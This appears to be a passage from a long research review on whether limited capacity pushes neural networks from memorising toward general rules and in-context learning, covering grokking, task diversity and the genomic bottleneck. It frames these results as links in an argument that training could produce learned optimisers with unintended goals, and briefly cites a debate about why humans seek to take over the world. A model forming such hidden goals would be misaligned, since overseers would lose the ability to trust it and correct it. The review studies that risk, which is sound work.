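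But gradient descent did much better than the typical solution, especially with few examples, so its chance of finding a region depends on more than the region's size. In most of their comparisons, the gap narrowed as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, since one that found evidence against the counting argument used at most 32 examples and one that supported it used many more. They caution that their small networks with two-valued weights differ from the usual kind.

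### When weight decay makes the rule cheaper

Weight decay gives training an explicit preference, and the reason it can favour a rule is easier to follow. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe training as minimising

prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of weight decay. A network gives each possible answer a score. Once it ranks the right answers first, it can reduce the prediction loss further by raising their scores, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay pulls the parameters back down.

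Suppose a network contains two circuits, internal mechanisms that each turn inputs into scores. One has memorised the training answers and the other applies a rule. If the rule produces equally high scores with smaller parameters, Varma and colleagues call it more efficient. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorising circuit, even after the network answers every training question correctly. If the rule is also slower to learn, the result is delayed generalisation, known as grokking. In a simplified simulation with both circuits built in, the researchers saw grokking only when the rule was both slower to learn and more efficient. When they made the rule less efficient, the test loss never fell.

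The rule's advantage depends on the amount of data, because a table needs another entry for each new example, while a rule that already answers it correctly needs no change. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored answer adds 1 to the sum of squared parameters and that the rule adds 36 however many examples there are. With 20 examples, the table has the smaller penalty. With 100, the penalty is 50α for the table and only 18α for the rule. The two are equal at 36 examples, and Varma and colleagues call such a point the critical dataset size. According to their theory, stronger weight decay may change how long grokking takes but shouldn't move this point.

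They tested the theory by trying to reverse grokking. They took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on far fewer examples than the critical size. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on unseen questions collapsed. Near the critical size, a network could end up with a mix of both circuits, and one settled at 83% accuracy on the test questions.

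The reversal is strong evidence that a capacity limit does not decide between the two solutions here. The network had the same number of parameters throughout and had already learned a working rule, but a change in the data was enough to make it memorise. The reversal also shows that weight decay does not always favour rules. With only 196 sums to learn, memorising may have required smaller weights than a rule in Barron and White's larger models.

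### Are larger models simpler?

Hubinger drew a stronger conclusion from double descent in *Inductive biases stick around*, a forum post from December 2019. An inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Hubinger argued that these biases still matter as datasets and models grow, which some people had disputed. His reasoning was that every network beyond the peak already has zero training error, so a larger network's better performance on new data must come from the inductive bias rather than a closer fit to the training data. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger of two networks that fit the same data perfectly is the simpler one.

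He was referring to a network's "essential complexity", which leaves out noise, and not to the length of a description that includes every digit of its parameters, many of which are noise. He did not know how to measure this essential complexity. It mattered to him because his case for learned optimisers relied on networks compressing their solutions, and large networks might not need to.

One commenter objected that a "simple" function could be either smooth, meaning that small changes in the input have small effects, or short to describe. Weight decay makes functions smoother without shortening their descriptions, and rounding the parameters does the reverse. This distinction exposes a serious gap in the argument, because sensitivity to the input, which peaks and then falls in double descent, measures smoothness, whereas the case for learned optimisers depends on training favouring short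 descriptions. Even if training did favour them, the solutions it finds could have short descriptions without being optimisers.

Another comment was that a search procedure makes a short computer program because it can loop over the same few lines. A basic feed-forward network uses each weight only once per input, so it has to build every round of the search separately, with its own weights. If one round takes 100 parameters, ten rounds take 1,000. By Wentworth's count, at 4 bits per parameter, that makes the region 2³⁶⁰⁰ times smaller than if the network could reuse the same 100. Training would also have to find each copy independently, because it adjusts each weight without coordinating the copies.

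The commenter made an exception for recurrent networks, which feed their own output back through the same weights. In a single pass, a transformer applies the same weights to every word in the input in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of another. But when a language model writes out its reasoning, each word it produces becomes input for the next pass, so it uses the same weights repeatedly in sequence. The objection is therefore weaker for such models than it was for the networks of 2019.

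### Measuring simplicity in larger networks

Wilson cites later work by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions than smaller models do. He also reports that trained models with more parameters can take up less memory once compressed than models with fewer, and calls the reason an open question. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) likewise concludes that larger models seem to have an additional preference for simplicity, though they need more computing power and memory.

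Compressed size matters because it limits how badly a network can do on new examples. Wilson gives a standard bound which, for an error rate between 0 and 1, becomes

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the number of bits in the compressed network, in a code fixed before training, and n is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, then with 95% probability its error on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% for an image classifier with millions of parameters. But the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it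 supports the first link of the chain and gives no help with the second.

The evidence on large networks is thinner than these results may suggest. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that the provable results mostly apply to restricted kinds of model, and that description length is hard to measure in trained networks. The preference for simple rules also depends on how developers set up the network. Pakman and colleagues cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who weakened this preference by changing the network's starting conditions and found that generalisation got worse.

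A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as an attempt to minimise the total number of bits needed to write down a rule and correct its mistakes on the data. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to write down and 0.1 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.01 bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, and beyond that the better rule needs fewer. In the paper's tests on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order the theory predicts.

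*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another experiment, in which networks could classify examples by a simple feature or a more complex one. They relied on the simple feature even when the complex one separated the classes by a wider margin. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), researchers have constructed noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn because the models' simplicity preference is so strong. The tasks include parity, where the right answer depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. A simplicity preference may therefore lead training to a compact rule that covers too few cases.

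### What only a hard limit can do

When a limit on stored bits rules out a complete table of the data, a network that does well on that data must have found some regularity, whatever its training settings. A preference for simpler solutions doesn't guarantee this, since it may favour memorising when there are few examples, and training may end before it takes effect. The first link of the chain therefore needs a hard limit only if the claim is that a learner *must* generalise or fail. The weaker claim, that learners often find general solutions, holds without one.

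For language models, the distinction matters mainly in fine-tuning. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparametrised, meaning they don't have more parameters than their training data requires. Rohin Shah, replying to Hubinger, similarly expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data, so he thought the case for learned optimisers should not depend on what happens beyond the peak. In pretraining, then, a shortage of storage and a preference for simplicity act together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In ordinary fine-tuning, where storage is plentiful, whether a model learns a rule depends on the data and the training method.

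## Training on many tasks: when a model learns how to learn

Song and Ye's networks learned a rule for a single task, division. Large language models can learn new tasks from examples in their input, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few words and their equivalents in an invented code it wasn't trained on can often work out the code and apply it to the next word. If capacity limits favour this ability too, the safety argument becomes more serious, because a procedure for learning new tasks is useful in far more situations than a rule for division.

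Researchers usually study in-context learning by training a small transformer on many related tasks. Each input contains examples from one task, followed by a question from the same task for the transformer to answer. If training includes only a fixed number of tasks, the transformer can succeed either by memorising them all and using the examples to pick the right one, or by learning a method that works out the answer from the examples alone. Only the method helps with a task that wasn't in the training set.

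### Two ways to predict the next answer

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks for which they could calculate the best possible version of each approach. A task is a list w of eight hidden weights, drawn from a normal distribution. Each example pairs a list x of eight random numbers with the answer y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. An input holds up to 16 examples.

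For a network that will only ever meet the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on, the best estimate of the hidden weights is an average over those tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where j runs over the examples seen so far. A task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. This is the memorising predictor. For a network that may meet any task from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

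ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains their answers and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, because small weights are more common than large ones. The formula contains no list of tasks.

With one weight instead of eight, ridge regression reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Suppose that training included only two tasks, y = x and y = −x, and that the network now sees two examples and has to answer for x = 3. Leaving out the noise in the examples gives these predictions:

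| Examples in the input | Right answer | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2), from the training task y = x | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4), from the new task y = 2x | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

The memorising predictor is better on the training task and far worse on the new one, where it predicts as if the task were the nearest one from training. Training loss measures only performance on the training tasks, so a network that learns ridge regression has a higher loss than one that learns the memorising predictor.

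### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers end up close to ridge regression if they train on enough tasks. An eight-layer transformer performed like the memorising predictor with up to about 64 tasks, then gradually approached ridge regression as the number of tasks grew.

To locate the switch, the researchers gave the network more examples of each task without adding tasks. This extra training pushed the network towards the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and towards ridge regression if it was above. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the eight-layer transformer and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller, four-layer one. Training the smaller one for four times as long didn't change its threshold.

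The difference between the two networks is what we would expect from a capacity limit, since a larger network should be able to memorise more tasks. Making the smaller network wider or deeper also raised its threshold. But widening the larger one had no effect, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that it was already so large that capacity no longer affected the threshold.

Even the smaller network may have had enough storage. A transformer of that shape has about 200,000 parameters, and 4,096 tasks amount to 32,768 weights. The network could store each weight with about 22 bits at Morris and colleagues' rate, or about five at Song and Ye's, and even five bits is fairly precise compared with the noise. The network may instead have been short of computation, because the memorising predictor has to compare the examples with thousands of stored tasks in a single pass.

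Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer looked general only because it remembered the training tasks roughly. They compared it with a predictor that replaces each training task with a cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud size that gives the best results on new tasks. The transformer did better, and they conclude that it uses a more sophisticated method than a blurred list of tasks. They also found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, although it made the predictions worse. They suspect that training contains other, hidden pressures of the same kind, which would be a preference rather than a capacity limit.

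### Running out of room or running out of time

In *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, Ottlik, Ri and colleagues studied transformers in a simplified statistical setting. They found that transformers with sufficiently restricted capacity shift from the best predictor for the training tasks to one suited to out-of-distribution tasks, and they attribute the shift to the restricted model being unable to memorise the training tasks fully. This is the most direct support for the claim that a capacity limit can produce a learning procedure as well as a rule. But Song and Ye found that shrinking a network also slows memorising, so the shift alone doesn't establish that the network lacked room to memorise the tasks.

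Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) analysed the extreme case in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, using a single-layer model with a simplified, linear form of attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The paper proves that this model needs only a small number of training tasks to come close to the best ridge regression on unseen tasks, provided that the number of examples in the input stays fixed. The model is too simple to hold a list of tasks and select from it, so it can learn little except a general method.

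Ordinary transformers have more options. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested whether capacity explains what these models do. They created K random items and gave each one a random label, +1 or −1. Each input contained 100 labelled items and then a repeat of one of them without its label. The network could answer by remembering the item's label from training or by finding the matching item in the input and copying its label, which also works for items it did not see in training.

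Nguyen and Reddy's transformer had one attention layer, which could learn to copy, followed by a small feed-forward network, which could memorise. With far fewer than about 10,000 items the transformer only memorised, and with far more it learned to copy. When they trained the feed-forward network separately, it showed no sign of reaching its capacity with as many as 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain the switch at about 10,000.

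They explain the switch as a race:

1. Both parts learn from the network's remaining errors.
2. While the feed-forward part memorises, those errors shrink, which slows down learning to copy.
3. If memorising finishes first, there are no errors left to learn from and the network never learns to copy.
4. Memorising takes longer with more items. The time grows roughly as K to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take five times as long.
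5. Above some number of items, copying wins.

The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the number of examples in the input, so the theory predicts that the threshold grows as that number to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Nguyen and Reddy trained transformers with inputs of different lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. A capacity explanation would not obviously predict any such relationship, so this is strong evidence for the race explanation, at least in a network this small.

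In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a network whose feed-forward part lacks the capacity to memorise every label always makes some errors, and it eventually learns to copy, however slowly. But even this depends on the data. When Nguyen and Reddy put equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels in every input, many more networks failed to learn copying. According to the theory, the usual small imbalance between the labels pushes the network in the right direction at the start of training, and without it the network can settle on a worse solution.

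### Parameters and working memory

Extra capacity helped in the largest of these experiments on learning to learn. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so that a scrambled "3" might have the label 7. They then gave a transformer a series of scrambled images with their labels and had it classify the next image.

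For comparison, they trained simple networks that saw only one image at a time and had to memorise every task. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size. The transformers, by contrast, could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including ones that were not in training, once they were large enough and had trained on enough tasks (at least 8,192).

Kirsch and colleagues distinguished three stages by checking whether accuracy improved from the first image in a series to the last. With few training tasks, the transformer recognised a familiar task at once and didn't improve. With more tasks, it improved only on familiar tasks, because it used the examples to identify which task it had been given. With thousands of tasks, it also improved on new scramblings and on pictures of clothing. The table gives its accuracy after training on digits and seeing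 99 examples of a new task. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent, one update per example | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% | 25.4% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% | 18.1% |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

The learned procedure did better than this simple form of gradient descent on all five collections, but on the last two it was not much better than guessing.

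An LSTM, in the last column, is an older type of network that reads its input step by step and stores what it has learned in a memory of fixed size. Kirsch and colleagues attribute its poor results to this memory limit. A transformer's working memory grows with its input. By their formula, a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per layer for each example has 25,600 numbers in working memory after 100 examples, while an LSTM with a memory of 1,000 numbers still has only 1,000. Among the several types of network they compared, those with similar amounts of working memory performed similarly despite very different parameter counts.

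Having too few parameters makes it harder for a network to memorise the training tasks, which may favour a general method, but too little working memory makes a general method harder to use, because the network has to store what it has learned from the examples so far. The claim that "limited capacity" leads to general learning is therefore probably wrong if it refers to working memory.

Even a shortage of parameters helps only up to a point, because the general method needs parameters too. According to Raventós and colleagues, earlier work on linear regression drew a new task for every input, which left no fixed list to memorise. In one such study, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), larger transformers were more accurate on most kinds of out-of-distribution input, though size made no clear difference on inputs with unusually large or small numbers. In *What learning algorithm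 is in-context learning?* (2022), the method that a transformer's predictions matched changed with its depth, and very wide and deep transformers came close to the best possible method. So a smaller network is more likely to generalise only if the larger one would have memorised.

Memorising also helped the models reach the general method. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers often made almost no progress for a long time, in one case about 35,000 training steps, before suddenly learning how to learn. During this plateau they memorised small regularities in the training tasks. Adding tasks made the plateau longer, possibly because it made this early memorising harder. The researchers also gave the network something easy to memorise by using the same shuffling of the labels in part of each training batch. The plateau disappeared, and the network still learned the general method. On this evidence,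 making memorising harder can delay general learning.

### In-context learning that fades

A network that has learned a general method doesn't always keep it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) extended an earlier experiment that had stopped after 500,000 training steps. With much longer training, in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even though the examples in the input were always enough to solve the task.

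*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same decline in a setting where the network could memorise every answer. Memorising was impossible in the paper's main experiments, because each of the roughly 410 million training inputs had its own set of hidden class vectors. The decline depends on memorising being possible, so a hard limit on storage would permanently keep the network from replacing its general method with a table of memorised answers.

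The strategy that replaces in-context learning can be more complex than a simple lookup table. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the later strategy combined memorised pairs of items and labels with the labels present in the input. It coexisted with in-context learning from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

Nguyen and Reddy's theory gives a mechanism. Once their network has learned to copy, its loss is roughly

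c e⁻ʷ + λw²/2,

where w is the strength of the copying circuit, λ is the weight decay on it, and c measures how much the feed-forward part has still to memorise. When c is 1,000 times λ, the loss is lowest at a w of about 5.2. When c has fallen to the same size as λ, the best w is only about 0.57. Copying fades because the network keeps paying for a circuit that it needs less and less. Without weight decay on w, the theory predicts no fading. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, weight decay removes the memorising circuit, but here it removes the general one, because Nguyen and Reddy applied much heavier weight decay to the copying circuit than to the memorising part.

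Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict both the effect of more tasks and the fading from a single formula. They treat a transformer's answer as a mixture of the memorising predictor and the general one. The balance between them depends on

η = γ N¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. If η is above zero, memorising dominates. Early in training N is small, so the simpler general method wins. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor counts for more, and at some point it outweighs the extra complexity.

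For example, if α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 100, memorising takes over when √N reaches 1,000, after a million steps. If doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK, because the list is twice as long, the switch comes after four million steps. If the additional tasks also halve ΔL, because a longer list gives answers closer to those of the general method, the switch comes after 16 million. With enough tasks, it could come so late that the model would still use the general method after any realistic amount of training.

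To apply the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary file compressors. They then fitted three numbers to the transformers' behaviour: α, γ and an exponent β that scales the complexity penalty. In the linear regression experiments, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, and it also did well on two other kinds of task, which is impressive for so few adjustable numbers. But compressed file size is only a stand-in for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, as the researchers acknowledge. Another limitation is that all three kinds of task offer essentially two strategies.

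The formula is consistent with *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses a different mathematical theory to explain fading by a similar shift from simple solutions with a higher loss to complex ones with a lower loss. Findings still differ for very large numbers of tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that further training then brings a transformer closer to ridge regression, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising in a different task, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn.

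Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the feed-forward layers. Wider networks memorised over a larger range of conditions, and the best-fitting β fell exponentially with width. In these experiments, training favours simple solutions, but less strongly in larger networks, which is roughly the opposite of what Hubinger inferred from double descent. A larger model may therefore memorise where a smaller one generalised, even if the smaller one also had enough capacity to memorise.

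Part of the pressure towards simplicity comes from the training objective itself. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that when a model is trained to predict each item in a sequence, its errors on every item, including the early ones, add to the loss. Suppose an input contains 50 examples, and the loss on each is 4 bits until the model has understood the task and 1 bit afterwards. A model that needs five examples to understand the task has a total loss of 65 bits, and one that needs ten has a total loss of 80. Simple explanations usually need fewer examples, so this objective favours a learner that forms simple explanations of whatever is in its input. The argument applies to a network of any size, and it concerns the simplicity of what the network infers from its input, not the number of bits stored in its parameters.

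### How far the learned methods reach

In their main tests, Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks, which were lists of weights, from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. A network can learn such tasks well without being able to learn very different ones. Elmoznino and colleagues report that current in-context learners can fail to generalise to novel tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found lower accuracy on colour photographs than on images of clothing, which suggests the same limitation.

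Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, found a much sharper limit. They trained 430 models of four types, including transformers and LSTMs. Their method searches for starting parameters and step sizes from which a network can learn a new task in a single training step, which makes it different from in-context learning. In one set of tasks, the network had to learn from noisy examples how to compute the remainder when a number below 100 is divided by some fixed number m, the modulus.

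When Bencomo and colleagues trained on odd moduli up to 40 and tested on even ones, the mean squared error on new moduli was between about 0.8 and 2.5. When they trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every type of network failed, with errors between 52 and 113. Always answering with the average remainder would give an error of about 80. The networks failed even when their examples covered every number from 0 to 99 and so already contained a slightly noisy version of every answer. An LSTM examined more closely produced curves resembling those of the training moduli, much as the memorising predictor answers 3 when the right answer is 6.

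Networks with random starting parameters did better on the distant moduli after ten ordinary training steps than the specially trained networks after their single step. The comparison is uneven, but it suggests that what the specially trained networks had learned about small moduli hurt their performance on distant ones.

Both versions of the experiment used 20 training moduli, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference. In the first version the new moduli lay between familiar ones, and in the second they lay outside the training range. *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning* also examines a kind of task diversity other than the number of tasks. It finds that as this diversity increases, transformers trained on linear functions move from a specialised solution to one that works out of distribution. Twenty tasks is very few compared with the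 thousands that Raventós and Kirsch needed, so Bencomo and colleagues' result doesn't rule out wider generalisation after training on a much broader range of tasks. The result also doesn't show whether smaller networks generalise further, because the researchers tried 16 sizes of each type of network but continued with whichever did best on unseen tasks of the kind used in training.

The second link of the chain therefore holds in some new situations and fails in others, depending largely on what training covered. These experiments don't test the third link, because none of them measures a goal. The researchers wanted correct answers and scored the networks only on those, so a wrong answer could only count as a lack of ability. Matching the answers of ridge regression also doesn't show that a network is a learned optimiser.

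In these experiments, the general method also keeps closer to the task set by whoever writes the examples. A network that uses ridge regression fits the new examples, while one that has memorised its training tasks answers as if the examples came from one of those tasks.

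## The genome as a capacity limit on evolution

People can learn to read, cook and mend bicycles, but nobody is born knowing how. In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that DNA passes on so little knowledge that each person has to relearn what their parents knew. He called this limit the genomic bottleneck, and thought that individual people would have been much worse at novel tasks if it had been less tight.

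Inborn skills are like memorised training tasks, and the ability to learn is like a general method. A child born with many skills would do well wherever those skills applied, but a child born with almost none needs to be able to learn them, and that same ability can also produce skills that no ancestor had.

Ngo was explaining why an AI system might become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky had just said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, relied on many memorised shallow patterns, and that this was very unlike how natural selection built humans. Ngo agreed, and named the bottleneck as one important difference between people and neural networks.

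He immediately added another: people evolved in environments where they had to survive all day instead of solving maths problems. In his view, people want to take over the world mainly because it closely resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. When Yudkowsky objected that this could not be the only reason, Ngo agreed. So even in the best-known version of the argument, the bottleneck explains people's general ability, and their goals come largely from the environment. Using the genome as an example of a capacity limit that produces unintended goals goes beyond Ngo's argument.

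### How little the genome can hold

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the size of the genome with the size of the brain it has to build. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 yes-or-no entries, or about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold up to about 200 million bits, enough to store the table about two thousand times.

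The human genome holds only about ten times as much information as the worm's, but the human cortex has about ten billion neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing the cortex's connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

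This capacity limit is real, but it applies to other animals too. A mouse's brain also has far more connections than its genome could list. The limit might help explain why large-brained animals learn at all, but it cannot by itself explain why people learn so much more than other mammals.

### Three accounts of the bottleneck

When the conversation appeared online, readers disagreed about what the bottleneck was. Wentworth took it to be the size of the genome and denied that size was a real constraint. Most of the human genome is junk, meaning DNA with no known use to the organism, and he argued that evolution would already have used this spare room if passing on more information had generally helped. He also thought that local search compresses information even when it has room to spare, so a small genome isn't needed to explain compact solutions.

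One reader replied that a long genome burdens an organism in two ways. Cells need energy and materials to copy it, though the existence of so much junk DNA suggests that this burden is small. Mutations also damage DNA in every generation, and natural selection has to remove the harmful ones. Junk DNA doesn't need this upkeep, so its existence doesn't show whether organisms could maintain more useful DNA. Wentworth accepted that this second burden exists but described it as fixed. He argued that an organism can pass on any amount of information, as long as each piece improves its fitness by enough to outweigh the mutations in that piece.

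Another reader offered a calculation that makes the price rise with length. Suppose that the average individual has n children, counting half of each child for each parent, and that one of them carries on to the next generation. Choosing one out of n takes log₂ n bits, and this is all the information selection has for repairing the genome. The genome loses function if

functional length × bits per base pair × mutation rate > log₂ n.

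With four children, selection provides two bits per generation. Suppose each base pair (one "letter" of DNA) holds two bits and one in 100 million mutates per generation, roughly the human rate. Mutation then destroys two bits per generation when the useful part of the genome is 100 million base pairs long, about 3% of the human total. On these assumptions, the other 97% could be junk even if the genome already held as much useful information as selection can maintain. The estimate is very rough, and the reader who proposed the formula had not studied evolutionary genetics. Still, the estimate shows why plenty of spare DNA is weak evidence against a limit on useful information.

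Other readers thought the genome's size was irrelevant. One argued that the genome can shape a mind only indirectly, by guiding how a brain develops, so it can make a child more interested in people but can't install a method for adding numbers. Beavers in captivity chew wood to no purpose, which suggests that they inherit something like an enjoyment of chewing rather than a plan for building dams. The same reader proposed testing this view by asking whether a few mutations could hardwire something like the hand movements for making flint tools. If they could, this hardwiring might have evolved within a few million years.

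The strongest form of this view has counterexamples. Deer can walk soon after birth. Another reader mentioned bees that resist a disease because of a cleaning behaviour, which the reader attributed to a single gene. Genes can evidently produce some specific behaviour, although it is hard to say how much of it depends on learning.

A third account is that animals have no mechanism for writing what they learn into their DNA, so their offspring cannot inherit it genetically. This would be true however large the genome was and however precisely it could control a brain. Natural selection can still add knowledge to the genome by favouring lucky mutations, but this takes many generations. If conditions change faster than that, inherited skills go out of date and an ability to learn becomes more valuable.

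Ngo answered that all three obstacles could be real and that he meant their combination. It is hard to get knowledge from the parents' brains into the genome, it is hard to get it out again into the children's brains, and a large genome is a disadvantage. He thought Wentworth was probably right that the disadvantage of a large genome was not the main reason genomes pass on so little. He said he would be wrong if they pass on so little because passing on more would not be very useful, which he considered unlikely but possible. For instance, evolution gave newborn deer the ability to walk, so the best explanation of why human babies can't walk might be that they don't need to. But deer had a very long time to evolve this skill, and Ngo was more interested in rapid changes.

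The burden of a larger genome limits how much evolution can store, much as a small number of parameters limits a model. The other two obstacles limit what can get into or out of the genome. If they are the main reason people rely on learning, people are a poor example of a learner that became general because it ran out of room. They may be closer to Raventós and colleagues' transformers, which needed a great variety of training tasks before they learned a general method. On the third account, learning is useful because conditions change.

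Parents do pass on knowledge by teaching, which further complicates the argument. The reader who proposed the flint-tool test pointed out that copying from other minds reduces the need to work things out, just as inherited skills would, and speculated that humans might be specialists in imitation who were less clever than Neanderthals. If teaching weakens the bottleneck's effect, that effect should have been weakest in the species that teaches most.

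### A genome for a neural network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the effect of a size limit by giving a neural network a very small "genome". The full network performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The genome is a second, much smaller network that only produces the weights of the full network (the parameters that set the strengths of its connections). Each neuron in the full network has a label made of binary digits. The genome network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. In the handwriting task, each label has ten binary digits, and for the neurons that receive the image, the label gives the position of a pixel, so the genome network can easily express rules about neighbouring pixels.

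The training went in cycles:

1. The researchers trained the full network briefly on its task, in this case on 10,000 images.
2. They trained the genome network to reproduce the weights that resulted.
3. They replaced the full network's weights with those the genome network produced, and began again.

After 500 cycles, they tested a "newborn" full network, whose weights came from the genome network with no further training. They also applied the method to small colour photographs in ten categories. Random guessing would score 10% in both cases.

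| Task | Parameters in full network | Parameters in genome network | Accuracy at birth | Accuracy after ordinary training without a genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | about 80% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 56% | 89% |

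A genome network with 1,973 parameters cannot store 636,010 unrelated weights, so it must have found regularities in them. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights, accuracy at birth fell to chance, which shows that the genome network had learned more than the typical size of a weight. The compression was even greater for BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships. The full network, with 3.3 million parameters, still performed excellently at birth when the genome network was about 3,500 times smaller.

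These results support the first link of the chain, that a capacity limit favours rules over memorising, but they fit poorly with Ngo's argument. The newborn networks inherited most of what their predecessors knew through a genome hundreds of times smaller than the network itself, so in this experiment a small genome did not create a need to learn everything afresh. But the tasks were simple, and the full networks were probably larger than they needed to be, since other researchers have removed 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. What a person learns while growing up may be much harder to compress.

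The experiment also removed one of the obstacles that Ngo had in mind, because the trained weights changed the genome in every cycle, as if parents could write their experience into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. They argue that the overall effect is still similar to that of natural selection, because an ability that animals learn can become innate over many generations if learning it quickly helps them survive. The unrealistic step is useful for the dispute about the bottleneck because, once experience could change the genome, the limit on the genome's size did little to stop skills from being passed down.

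Shuvaev and colleagues also give a simple reason to expect that inherited skill is useful, which bears on Ngo's test of his own claim. In their model, an animal's chance of being alive changes with each step of its life according to

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − β(1 − c(t))],

where c is the share of decisions it gets right and β is the cost of a mistake. If β is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. In their simulation, animals born with high ability replaced the others within several dozen generations. The researchers point out that this does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

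### Does a small genome help with new tasks?

Ngo's claim was about novel tasks, and the results on those were mixed. Shuvaev and colleagues took a network whose genome had adapted to handwritten digits and trained it on pictures of clothing. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network starting from random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suggest that the digit task is too simple for a network to learn anything general about images from it.

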